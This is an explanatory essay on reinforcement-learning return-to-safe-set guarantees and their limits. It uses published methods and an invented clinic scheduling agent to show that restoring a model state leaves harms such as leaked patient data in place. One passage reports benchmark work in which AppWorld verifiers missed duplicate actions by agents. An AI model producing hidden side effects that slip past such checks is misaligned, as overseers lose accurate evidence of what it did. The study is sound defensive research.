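# Irreversible harms that a return to a safe state does not undo

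## What a return-to-safe-set guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A researcher can restart a simulation after an error, but outside a simulation there are some errors from which the agent cannot recover. A model helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again on its own, and a robot arm cannot pick up a part it has pushed off the table. Researchers who work on *safe exploration* look for ways to let an agent learn and act without ending up in such situations. One recurring idea is to let the agent enter only situations from which it can return.

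A *return guarantee* formalizes that idea. The designer marks certain states of the system as acceptable, and the agent must act so that it can get back to them with a stated probability, under a stated model of how the system behaves. In simulations, such guarantees have kept rovers out of craters. They are much less relevant to harms that remain after the agent returns. For example, a delivery robot can drive back to its depot after it has injured a pedestrian, and a program can close a folder after a stranger has copied the contents. What a given guarantee covers depends on its exact wording, which takes a little mathematics to state.

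### States, policies and ergodicity

Designers usually write return guarantees for a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random with set probabilities. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, explains that "Markov" means the next state depends only on the latest state and action. An earlier event has no influence unless the designer has included some record of it in the state.

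The *model state* consists of the variables the designer uses to state the guarantee. For a planetary rover, these might be its square on a map and what it knows about the terrain. The *world state* is the full condition of the world, including other people's knowledge, plans and records. The guarantee does not cover any part of the world state that lies outside the model state. The *safe set* is the model states the designer has marked as acceptable. An *excursion* is one departure from the safe set followed by an attempted return.

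In Dai's definition, one state is *reachable* from another if the system has a positive probability of arriving there after some number of steps. That probability can be tiny, so reachability alone guarantees little. *Ergodicity* is a stronger condition. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an environment ergodic if, from any state, some policy reaches any other state with certainty; informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter textbook definition, in which the system must keep circulating through a single group of states under every fixed policy. The weaker definition is the one that matters for return guarantees. It requires only that a suitable policy exist, which is close to what Dai calls a communicating MDP.

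Before 2012, most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, meaning that every state can eventually be reached from every other, and papers presented this as a harmless technical assumption. It is false for a helicopter or a rover, and an algorithm that relies on it will try every action at least once, including those it cannot recover from.

### Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety

Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a *safety level*, δ, and allow only policies that keep a return possible with at least that probability. They consider requiring a certain return too restrictive, because almost every physical system has some very small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks it. Their example is a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter, who stays low enough that shutting the machine down would still land it safely.

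The definition involves two policies. The outbound policy, $\pi_o$, does the exploring. At some moment $T$, the recall time, somebody calls the agent back, perhaps because fuel is running low, and a return policy, $\pi_r$, takes over. The outbound policy is δ-safe with respect to a home state $s_0$ and the recall time $T$ if and only if

$$\exists\, \pi_r \ \text{ such that } \ E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\, E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big] \Big] \;\ge\; \delta .$$

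In the formula, $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the system ever reaches the home state and 0 otherwise, so the innermost average is the probability that the return policy reaches home from $S_T$, the agent's state when it is recalled. The next average is over all the states the agent might be in when recalled. The outermost average, $E_\beta$, accounts for the designer's uncertainty about the transition probabilities $P$. The belief β is a probability distribution over the possible values of $P$.

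The return policy comes before all the averages in the definition, so a single policy has to serve for every set of dynamics that the belief allows. Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to looser definitions. The number δ covers both bad luck and ignorance. A level of 0.99 is compatible with a one-per-cent chance of an accident on a well-understood route, or with a one-per-cent chance that the map is wrong and no way home exists. $B_{s_0}$ records only whether the agent returns. It takes the same value whether the agent came home at once or after a long detour, and whatever it did on the way. At the end of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant that requires the agent to return within a fixed number of steps.

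For convenience, they also assume that the recall time is exponentially distributed with parameter 1 − γ, which in discrete time means the same small chance of recall at each step. With γ = 0.999, the value in their largest experiment, the outbound policy runs for about a thousand steps on average. A fixed deadline also works.

Checking the condition exactly is intractable in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a very large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof builds an MDP in which the way home runs through states that represent the true-or-false variables of a logical formula. A move out of such a state succeeds only if its variable is true, and the belief gives every assignment of truth values the same weight. A route home then exists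 in at least one possible world exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3SAT problem, which is also NP-hard.

A stricter condition that is easier to check therefore replaces the exact one. It uses a single MDP with averaged transition probabilities instead of the belief, and subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain. The result never exceeds the true probability of return, so any policy that passes is δ-safe under the belief. Some safe policies fail the test because the method can overestimate the chance of failure, as it did by a factor of two in one small grid world. The computation first finds the best return policy and then the best outbound policy compatible with it.

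Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, with a rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They scored each run by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell. Ordinary exploration scored 3,214 because the rover got stuck in a crater. With the safety level δ at 0.98, the score was 7,680, rising to 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Exploration was impossible at δ = 1. The rover learned more about the terrain at lower safety levels, but even at 0.98 it learned more than with ordinary exploration, which ignored whether it could return.

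### SafeMDP

Moldovan and Abbeel's method has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduce this computation by checking separately whether a place is safe and whether the agent can get in and out of it. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not the value of a safety feature, such as one based on the steepness of a slope. This feature must stay above a threshold everywhere the agent goes.

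The agent starts from a seed of states that the designer knows to be safe and that connect to one another by safe paths. From a current set $S$ of such states it may expand only into states that pass three tests at once:

$$\text{Allowed}(S) = \text{Safe}(S) \cap \text{Enter}(S) \cap \text{Return}(S).$$

$\text{Safe}(S)$ contains the states that the agent can classify as safe from what it knows about $S$, without visiting them. This is possible because the safety feature varies smoothly, so a state close to one well above the safety threshold must also be above it. A small tolerance allows for measurement error. $\text{Enter}(S)$ contains the states that the agent can enter from $S$ in one step. $\text{Return}(S)$ contains the states from which it can get back to $S$, by a path of any length, passing only through states it has classified as safe. The agent then measures the safety feature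 in the new states, updates a Gaussian process (a statistical model that estimates unmeasured values from nearby measurements, with error margins) and expands the set again.

Turchetta and colleagues use δ in SafeMDP for the probability of *failure*. Their main theorem holds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits during exploration lies above the safety threshold. Moldovan and Abbeel use δ for the safety level, a lower bound on the chance of getting home after a recall. A cautious designer would therefore set δ to 0.01 in SafeMDP and to 0.99 in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. Since SafeMDP assumes known, deterministic transitions, a return is certain if the states are classified correctly, so the only uncertainty is in the classification. From here on, δ means the safety level, as in Moldovan and Abbeel.

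Turchetta and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, which had a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable ground within 525 iterations. A version that checked the slopes but not the way back soon got stuck in a state with no safe move onward. Another version, which checked only whether a return was possible on the map, crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The comparison is good evidence that an explorer needs both checks. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiment used narrower error margins than the theorem requires, chosen to aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

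The construction is still in use. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) filters candidate states with similar reachability and returnability operators. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the return operator to environments where moves can have unintended outcomes, so a possible return is not necessarily an assured one. Its basic operator admits states from which the agent can *potentially* return while staying within safe states. It also requires that the planned return withstand one random deviation.

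### Backup, reset and recovery policies

Other designers give the agent a second policy instead of mapping returnable states. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) describe a *backup policy* that takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and leads it back to a known, safe area. They tested it on a simulated gas turbine, where many states looked harmless by their current reward but inevitably led to damage later.

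With a *learned reset policy*, the agent learns how to get back while it learns the task. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to attempt the task and another to undo it. Before each step of the task, the reset policy estimates the prospect of getting back after the proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes control before the action is taken.

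*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) treats a full reset as often impractical or inefficient. Its *recovery policy* takes over when a learned estimate of future risk grows too large, and steers the agent only as far as a nearby state that is safe enough.

Control engineers first define the set of states that the system should return to. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls a set *control invariant* if some permitted way of steering keeps the system inside it forever. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, pairs such a set with a backup policy that drives the system into it from the surrounding region within a fixed time, without breaking a constraint on the way.

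The thresholds in these methods run in different directions, which makes published figures easy to misread.

| Method | Number the designer sets | What the number measures | Stricter when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | δ | Probability of getting home after a recall | Higher |
| Turchetta and colleagues | δ | Probability of visiting an unsafe state | Lower |
| Hans and colleagues | τ | Reward below which a transition counts as damage | Higher |
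| Eysenbach and colleagues | $Q_{min}$ | Lowest acceptable prospect of a successful reset | Higher |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | $\varepsilon_{risk}$ | Discounted probability of breaking a constraint later | Lower |

Sometimes the agent has no policy that leads back to the safe set, and a person has to help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues point out that most work on learning without resets assumes a fully reversible environment. They drop this assumption and train an agent to recognise when it is stuck and call a human supervisor. On difficult simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. Their model treats a call for help as an action that, by definition, returns the system to one of its starting states.

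### Why designers like return guarantees

The guarantee is appealing largely because the designer has fewer rules to write. The usual way to keep a robot safe is to penalise dangerous states and forbid dangerous actions one by one. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that in complex environments this means writing a great many rules, each with its exceptions: a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping. A requirement to be able to return replaces many of these rules, and the designer need not foresee every way an excursion could go wrong. Hans and colleagues note that industrial plants often already run on a basic controller, which can serve as the backup policy if it acts safely.

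A return-to-safe-set guarantee also makes the mathematics more tractable. Nobody can directly verify that a system with uncertain behaviour will stay safe over an unlimited future. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) instead uses an invariant set and a backup policy. If the system can reach the set within a limited time, and the backup policy then keeps it there with high probability, checking safety over that limited time is enough.

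The methods also work on the harms that they model. In a simulated task in which an arm pushes a puck, Eysenbach and colleagues' agent eventually earned the same reward as a conventional learner while needing half as many hard resets, in which somebody restores the environment by hand. For a simulated running robot beside a cliff, their method cut hard resets by an order of magnitude and substantially raised the final reward. Some hard resets remained, since an imperfect reset policy can miss a dangerous state early in training. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL traded off task successes against constraint violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

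A high average reward can mask dead ends, which is another reason to look for them explicitly. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a long, safe route or a short one through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that somebody destroys it. The robot averages about 89 points per trip on the short route and 80 on the long one, so a designer who looks only at that average sends it through the crowd, where it will almost surely be destroyed if it keeps making trips.

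### Recovering the state and recovering the world

In all these examples, the model state can represent the loss that counts, such as a rover in a crater or a puck out of reach. A return guarantee certifies *state recoverability*, the ability to restore the model state to the safe set. *World recoverability* is the ability to restore the world in every respect that matters to the people affected. The two can coincide, as they nearly do for a rover alone on Mars, but they differ when an excursion changes something that matters to somebody and the designer has left it out of the state. Suppose a robot knocks a cup off a table and the supervisor replaces it with an identical one. If the model state records only the cup's position, the reset is complete, even if the first cup was a gift from the owner's grandmother. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the everyday meaning of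 safety as freedom from harm or danger, which concerns the world. Whether a return guarantee provides safety in that sense depends on how much of what matters the designer has included in the state.

### An invented example: the clinic's scheduling agent

The following made-up case tests return guarantees against different kinds of harm. A medical clinic uses a software agent to manage its appointments. The agent can run on either a language model or hand-written rules. The model state has three parts. The calendar entries record which patient sees which doctor and when. The folder permissions record which staff accounts can open which patient files. The outgoing-message queue holds messages the agent has written but the mail server has not yet sent.

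Every morning before opening time, the practice manager checks the calendar, the file permissions and the message queue, then saves the configuration. The safe set contains this saved configuration and any other in which no doctor has two patients at once, only the staff treating a patient can open that patient's file, and no unapproved message is waiting in the queue. The saved configuration is also the home state $s_0$. During the day the agent follows its outbound policy and sometimes leaves the safe set for a while. When a doctor calls in sick, for instance, it may briefly double-book a colleague while it moves a dozen appointments, open a batch of files to a stand-in who will treat only some of those patients, and queue a notice to each patient. The recall time $T$ is when the manager presses a button marked "restore". A return policy then rewrites the calendar from the saved copy, resets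 the permissions and makes the queue match its saved contents.

The clinic's supplier guarantees that the agent can restore the morning's configuration with probability 0.99 per excursion. In the other 1% of excursions, the calendar service might reject the changes, or a permission might stay open because another program has locked the file. In Moldovan and Abbeel's terms, the agent's policy is δ-safe at δ = 0.99, with the morning's configuration as home. Suppose also that the figure is correct and that the supplier measured it under conditions like the clinic's.

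## Checking the guarantee against chance and opponents

A return guarantee can fail even for the variables it covers. Before relying on the supplier's figure of 0.99 per excursion, the clinic's practice manager should ask how the supplier defined it, how many excursions it has to cover, and whether it allows for someone trying to prevent the return.

### Three definitions that are too loose

δ-safety requires a single return policy that works often enough across all the dynamics the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions and built a small MDP to refute each one.

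The simplest safety rule lists safe states and actions and forbids everything else. A counterexample MDP shows that this rule can fail. In it, two policies start in state S with the same action and pass through the same state, B. One policy then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating action c and ends up in a dead end with probability 1. Each repetition has a 0.1 chance of going wrong, so a run that reaches B has about a 35% chance of surviving ten repetitions and less than a 1% chance of surviving 44. B can't be classed as safe or unsafe on its own, because the danger depends on what the agent does there and how often. At the clinic, if permissions occasionally get stuck open, opening a batch of files to a stand-in doctor once is a small risk, but reopening it for every appointment is a much larger one, even though both policies pass through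 the same configurations. SafeMDP can work with sets of states because each of its moves has only one possible outcome, so repeating a safe move adds no risk.

The other two definitions treat uncertainty about the world too generously. Let $R(\pi_r, P)$ be the probability that return policy $\pi_r$ gets the agent home when the true dynamics are $P$. Leaving out the outbound journey, the three conditions are:

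$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{a way back exists:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_\beta\big[\exists\,\pi_r:\ R(\pi_r,P)=1\big]\ \ge\ \delta\\
\text{safe on average dynamics:}\quad & \exists\,\pi_r:\ R\big(\pi_r,\,E_\beta[P]\big)\ \ge\ \delta\\
\text{δ-safety:}\quad & \exists\,\pi_r:\ E_\beta\big[R(\pi_r,P)\big]\ \ge\ \delta
\end{aligned}
$$

The top condition lets the return policy differ from world to world, as if the agent knew which world it was in. Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample has two equally likely worlds. The way back from B runs through state U in one and through state L in the other. A way back exists in both, so the condition holds with probability 1. But an agent at B does not know which route to take, and if a wrong turn is final, its chance of getting home is 0.5. The clinic would be in this position if it had two backups, one of them corrupt, and restoring from either overwrote the other.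 The manager should therefore ask the supplier to name the restore procedure in advance and to measure how often that procedure works.

More information can make a risky move acceptable. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the explorer at first avoids a move because it has seen no way back, then makes the move after seeing more of the map. In another grid world, an unseen square has five equally likely heights, one of which would block the return, so the true probability of return is 0.8. An explorer with δ = 1 stays away, while one with δ at 0.6 or below makes the move. The threshold is 0.6 rather than 0.8 because the approximate test counts the 0.2 risk of failure as 0.4.

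Checking safety on the average dynamics is a less obvious mistake. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The average model gives each push a 0.5 chance of success, so at least one of ten pushes appears to succeed with probability 0.999. But if the first push fails, the rest will too, so the actual chance of getting home is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel's own counterexample also has two equally likely worlds, and repeating one action is unsafe under the belief but safe under the average.

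The mistake also matters in practice. In their Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel imposed a safety level of 0.98 on the average dynamics, and the rover did as badly as with no safety constraint. Using the average dynamics reduced planning time from 5.9 to 2.6 seconds per step.

The supplier's 0.99 could have the same problem. If it comes from tests at a hundred clinics, it might mean that every clinic's restore fails 1% of the time, or that one clinic has a calendar service that always rejects the changes. Both cases give the same figure for a single excursion at a randomly chosen clinic, but very different figures for a whole day.

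### How risk accumulates

The definition of δ-safety concerns a single recall, but the clinic's agent might make 40 excursions a day. If the excursions are independent, the probability that a return is possible after all 40 is $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. On about one day in three, at least one excursion would make it impossible to return to the morning's configuration. The probability of getting through a five-day week without such a failure is about 0.13.

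Suppose the manager wants a total probability of 0.99 over 10,000 excursions, or 250 working days. Each excursion may then fail with probability at most

$$1 - 0.99^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.000001,$$

or about one in a million. Testing can hardly establish so low a rate. Even without a single failure, the supplier would need about three million independent trials to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. The clinic would take 300 years to make that many excursions.

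Real excursions are often dependent. An outage of the calendar service at ten o'clock, for example, spoils every return until the service recovers. The *union bound* covers such cases. If excursion $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then

$$\Pr[\text{at least one of } n \text{ excursions fails}] \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n ,$$

however the failures are related. For 40 excursions at 1% each, the bound is 0.4, so the clinic has at least a 0.6 chance of a day without a failure. The actual probability could be as high as 0.99 if all the failures fall on the same days, as they would if one clinic in a hundred had a permanent fault. For 10,000 excursions at one in a million each, the bound is 0.01, almost the same as under independence. For the clinic's week it is 2, which is no help, since no probability exceeds 1.

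The union bound still requires a $p_i$ that is accurate for each excursion in actual use. If the supplier tested every excursion from a freshly restored configuration, the 1% may not apply to an excursion that follows a failed return.

A designer can also define safety over the whole run. In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) call a policy safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system is in the safe set at *every* time step, so δ is the maximum probability of failure. A learning agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot optimise for this demanding requirement directly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore constrain the discounted amount of time that the agent spends in the safe set. The result guarantees safety only up to a chosen time, and only if a much safer policy exists. Guaranteeing a failure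 probability of at most 1% over 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, requires some policy with a failure probability of no more than about one in 27,000.

### Replacing chance with an opponent

Suppose the clinic can restore its configuration from either of two backups, and random faults independently make each one unavailable 1% of the time. The clinic can then restore its configuration with probability $1 - 0.01^2 = 0.9999$. But if an intruder is able to disable both backups and wants to, the clinic has no way back. Adding a third backup raises the probability of surviving random faults, but doesn't help against an intruder who can reach that one too.

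The designer checks the guarantee against chance by averaging over what might happen, and against an opponent by assuming the opponent's worst move and asking whether the agent can still return to a safe state. Control theorists study the case with an opponent as a *reach-avoid game*, in which one player tries to steer a system into a target set without breaking any constraints on the way, and the other tries to prevent it. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) calls the player who wants to reach the target the attacker. These labels are confusing for a return guarantee, where the agent is the "attacker" and the intruder is the "defender".

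They score a run of the game that starts at time $t$ and ends at time $T$ by

$$\mathcal{V} = \min_{\tau\in[t,T]}\ \max\Big\{\, l(x_\tau,\tau),\ \max_{s\in[t,\tau]} g(x_s,s) \Big\}.$$

Here $x_s$ is the state at time $s$. The function $l$ is zero or negative when the system is in the target set, and $g$ is zero or negative when the system obeys the constraints. For an arrival time $\tau$, the larger of the two terms is zero or negative only if the system is in the target at $\tau$ and has broken no constraint so far. The minimum selects the best arrival time. The agent tries to minimize the score, and the opponent tries to maximize it. The states from which the agent can force a score of zero or less form the *capture basin*, and a return guarantee against this opponent holds only inside it.

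*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing such sets. It assigns each state a number whose sign shows which player can win. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game, assuming that at each moment the agent makes its best move and the opponent makes the reply that is worst for the agent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, illustrate it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The *backward reachable set* contains the positions from which the second aircraft can force a conflict whatever the first pilot does. The second aircraft may respond to the first pilot's current move but may not foresee later ones. A guarantee under these rules also holds against undirected disturbances such as wind, because it accounts for the worst possible gust.

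Bansal and colleagues also distinguish a reachable *set*, which concerns where the system is at the end of a period, from a reachable *tube*, which concerns the whole period. Safety usually requires the tube, since an aircraft can fly into another's path and out again before the period ends. The computation required to calculate either one on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

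Other methods ask whether the agent can stay safe indefinitely. A control invariant set $S$ is *robustly invariant* if the agent can stay inside it whatever the disturbance:

$$\forall x\in S\ \ \exists a\in A\ \ \forall d\in D:\quad f(x,a,d)\in S .$$

The function $f$ gives the next state, $A$ is the set of available actions and $D$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, studies the largest set of states from which a system can satisfy its constraints forever. Engineers often use a *safety filter* to keep a system inside such a set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a "least-restrictive" version, which overrides the normal controller only when the system is about to leave the safe set.

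### The bound on the opponent

These guarantees apply only to opponents whose moves lie within $D$. Bansal and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues, and *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) all require the opponent's inputs to come from a bounded set.

Physical limits often justify the bound. In a simulated chase in Paudel and Borquez (2026), *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, the pursuer moves as fast as its target but can turn only three-quarters as sharply. This limit holds however hostile the pursuer is, so the calculation does not need to account for its motives.

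The bound is much harder to justify for human attackers. Designers usually take their bounds from experts or data, as Seo and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. Experts can list known attacks, but an attacker has good reason to look for a new one. Data describe earlier attackers, who had not seen the new defence. Someone who wants to disable the clinic's backups might guess a password, exploit an unknown fault in the backup software, or bribe the person who maintains it. If the designer widens $D$ to include everything a person might do, there may be no configuration left from which the agent is guaranteed to return.

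A narrower bound is still useful if the designer can make it true. For example, the clinic could keep one backup disconnected from the network, so that no remote intruder can disable both. The guarantee should then state that the agent can return after a remote attack, but perhaps not after an attack by someone with a key to the building. Even within that bound, an intruder who only wants to copy patient files may let the agent return and still keep what they have learned.

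### Safety filters under model uncertainty

Recent work on safety filters has reduced the errors from an imperfect model. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes the controller knows the exact state, but a robot usually has only a noisy estimate. Paudel and Borquez include the estimate's uncertainty in the state. They also replace the random measurement errors, which have no upper limit, with an opponent who can choose any error up to three standard deviations.

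They tested the method in the simulated chase, with 7,500 runs at each of three levels of initial uncertainty. At the lowest level, 31.4% of runs ended in a collision without a filter and 30.4% with a standard filter, which treated the estimate as accurate and intervened too late. With their filter, the collision rate was 2.5% at that level and 0.3% and 0.1% at the higher levels. But their filter intervened much more often, in 91 to 100% of runs, compared with 20 to 23% for the standard filter.

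The 2.5% also illustrates accumulated risk. Paudel and Borquez prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of being in collision at any single instant is at most about 1.1%. They do not claim a guarantee for a whole run, which consists of many instants. Part of the excess over 1.1% may also come from errors in the neural network that approximates the safe set. In a different test with a simulated quadrotor, the filter had no collisions in 2,000 runs, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.19%. At that failure rate, an agent making 40 independent excursions a day would fail at least once on about 7% of days.

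Seo and Bajcsy deal with disturbances that a robot cannot observe directly, such as the amount of oil on a spatula when it serves an egg. Their system learns to predict the results of its actions from camera images, then plans for the worst plausible outcome. It sets the range of plausible outcomes with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates error margins on held-out data. Filters that rely only on the usual prediction can overestimate safety, while planning for too wide a range makes the robot overcautious. On a physical robot arm, their filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Because it is calibrated on past cases, it gives much less assurance against a person deliberately looking for a new disturbance than against disturbances like those in the data.

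### Safe sets that go out of date

A safe set can also change while the agent is away. Suppose a stand-in doctor starts the day with twelve patients, and the saved configuration lets her account open their files. She finishes at three o'clock, and the agent removes her access. At six, the manager presses "restore" to fix an unrelated calendar problem. The agent restores the morning's permissions, which reopens the twelve files to her account and to anyone who has obtained her password. The return still counts as a success under the definition of δ-safety, because the system is back in its home state.

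The error is treating the saved configuration as safe for the whole day. It complied with the clinic's rule on access to patient files in the morning but broke that rule by evening. Fisac and colleagues' method can represent this change because its target set and constraints can vary over time. The target can even split into several parts or disappear. A return then counts only if the state is acceptable at the moment of arrival, and the calculation takes no more computation than it would with fixed sets. However, their main formulation doesn't cover what happens after arrival, so a return at 2:59 to permissions that become unsafe at 3:00 would still count. They mention a stricter variant in which the constraints must hold until the end of the period.

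This works for changes the designer can schedule, such as the end of a shift. For other changes, the designer can make the safe set depend on current conditions. A safety certificate normally applies only to the conditions it was computed for, so Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a single certificate that takes the shape of the track boundary, the surface friction and the size of possible disturbances as inputs. A full-scale car using it stayed within its lateral limits in every test session, even close to the limit of its grip and when the driver tried to leave the track.

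Sahin and colleagues could do this because they knew in advance which conditions would matter. If a thief steals the stand-in doctor's laptop, her access becomes dangerous while she is still treating patients. The theft doesn't change the calendar, the permissions or the message queue, so checking them would still show the configuration as safe.

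## Comparing the guarantee's state with the world

The theft of the laptop does not change the model state, so neither more testing nor a higher safety level would reveal it. A short proof shows how general this limit is and what a designer must add to overcome it.

### The map from world states to model states

Let $W$ be the set of possible world states and $S$ the set of model states. The map $\varphi: W \to S$ takes each world state to the model state that describes it. At the clinic, $\varphi$ keeps the calendar, the folder permissions and the message queue. It drops everything else, including the colour of the waiting-room chairs and what a visitor remembers, so many world states share each model state. Designers leave out detail on purpose, since nobody could compute with a model that kept all of it. The omission causes no trouble as long as the world states that share a model state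 are equally good for everyone.

Let $h(w)$ list the harm to each affected person in world state $w$. Suppose two world states differ in harm but share a model state:

$$\varphi(w_1)=\varphi(w_2), \qquad h(w_1)\neq h(w_2).$$

Any check written in terms of model states is a function $g$ on $S$. Its values for the two worlds, $g(\varphi(w_1))$ and $g(\varphi(w_2))$, are equal because $\varphi(w_1) = \varphi(w_2)$. A check that tracked harm correctly would have to give different values for the two worlds, so no check written in terms of model states can track harm correctly.

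The argument applies directly to δ-safety. In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the model state returns to the home state, which happens in both worlds or in neither. Raising δ from 0.99 to 1 makes this return more likely, but the model state on arrival is still the same in both worlds. If a designer checks every model state along the way instead of only the last one, the proof applies to whole histories. Two histories of the world that produce the same sequence of model states then either both pass or both fail.

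The proof does not depend on a particular theory of harm. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2019) argues for measuring an agent's impact by changes in what people and other agents are still able to attain, rather than by differences in the state of the world. A designer who agrees can let $h$ measure losses in that ability, and the result is the same.

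### A public link open for ten minutes

Suppose the clinic's agent is arranging cover for a sick doctor. It tries to give the stand-in access to the day's patient list, which shows names and reasons for visits, but mistakenly creates a link that lets anyone open the list. Ten minutes later it removes the link, and at noon the manager presses "restore". The folder permissions are now exactly as they were that morning.

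| During the ten minutes | World state after the restore | Who is worse off | Model state after the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the list | As before, as far as the list is concerned | Nobody | Morning's configuration |
| A stranger opened it | The stranger knows who is seeing a doctor, and why | The patients on the list | Morning's configuration |
| A stranger copied it | The stranger also has a file that the clinic cannot delete | The patients, for as long as the file exists | Morning's configuration |
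| A stranger copied it and passed it on | An unknown number of people have the file | The patients, who may never learn who has read it | Morning's configuration |

The supplier's figure of 0.99 is the probability of reaching the state in the last column, so it is equally true in all four rows. Only in the top row has the clinic restored the world as well as the model state, because changing a permission does not make people forget what they have read. Checking the whole sequence of model states would show that the link was open for ten minutes, but that is also the same in every row. If the file service keeps an access log, the designer could add it to the model state to distinguish the top row from the other three, but the log would not show what a stranger did with the list afterwards.

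Automated tests of AI agents provide measured examples of the same problem. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps and programs check the resulting data. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to three coworkers who have not paid for a work dinner. Abrich added a fourth request that repeated one of the three. The tests match requests to coworkers by recipient, so they merged the duplicate with the original before checking anything, and the run passed. The duplicate was in the database, but the relevant φ here is set by the data that the tests use.

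Repeating the last action wrote extra data in five of 16 task templates, and the tests missed it in two. Adding a count of new records fixed both. Abrich, who runs a company that develops software for checking the effects of automated actions, chose his edits after reading the tests' source code, so the results show that such gaps exist but not how common they are. Agents also make this mistake unprompted. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, agents issued the same payment request twice in 29 of the 249 runs that created one, although all 29 runs failed the tests.

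### When recovering the state is enough

State recoverability implies world recoverability under two conditions. The model state must show every harm-relevant difference:

$$\varphi(w)=\varphi(w') \ \Rightarrow\ h(w)=h(w') \qquad \text{for all } w, w' \in W.$$

The guarantee must also account for harm that people suffer during the excursion. For example, a return could count as successful only if that harm stays below a limit the people affected would accept.

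If the displayed condition holds, harm depends only on the model state, so the designer can work out the harm in each model state and put only acceptable ones in the safe set. Every successful return ends in one of these states, and the limit on harm along the way rules out a return that caused too much harm before it got there. The world therefore recovers whenever a return succeeds, so if returns succeed with probability at least δ, the world recovers with at least that probability. The displayed condition is stronger than necessary, because it only has to hold for model states in the safe set. Two world states that share an *unsafe* model state may differ in harm without affecting the guarantee, since no successful return ends there.

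Some common failures come close to meeting both conditions. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of AI agents, describes the ability to roll back after a mistake as necessary for running an agent safely, but does not claim that it is sufficient. Its examples of harm are deleted files, wrongly installed packages and incorrect database entries. All of these appear in the machine's state, and if the rollback comes before anyone has relied on the bad data, little else needs repair.

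### The box and the rug

A designer who finds that the model state does not record a harm can add the missing variable or change the world so that the variable no longer matters. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested both remedies on agents whose models contain everything they need for their task but omit something people care about. In the main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. Its model omits the rug, so it takes the shortest route and dirties the rug. A return guarantee written in the same variables would not help, because the robot could satisfy it by pushing the box back over the rug.

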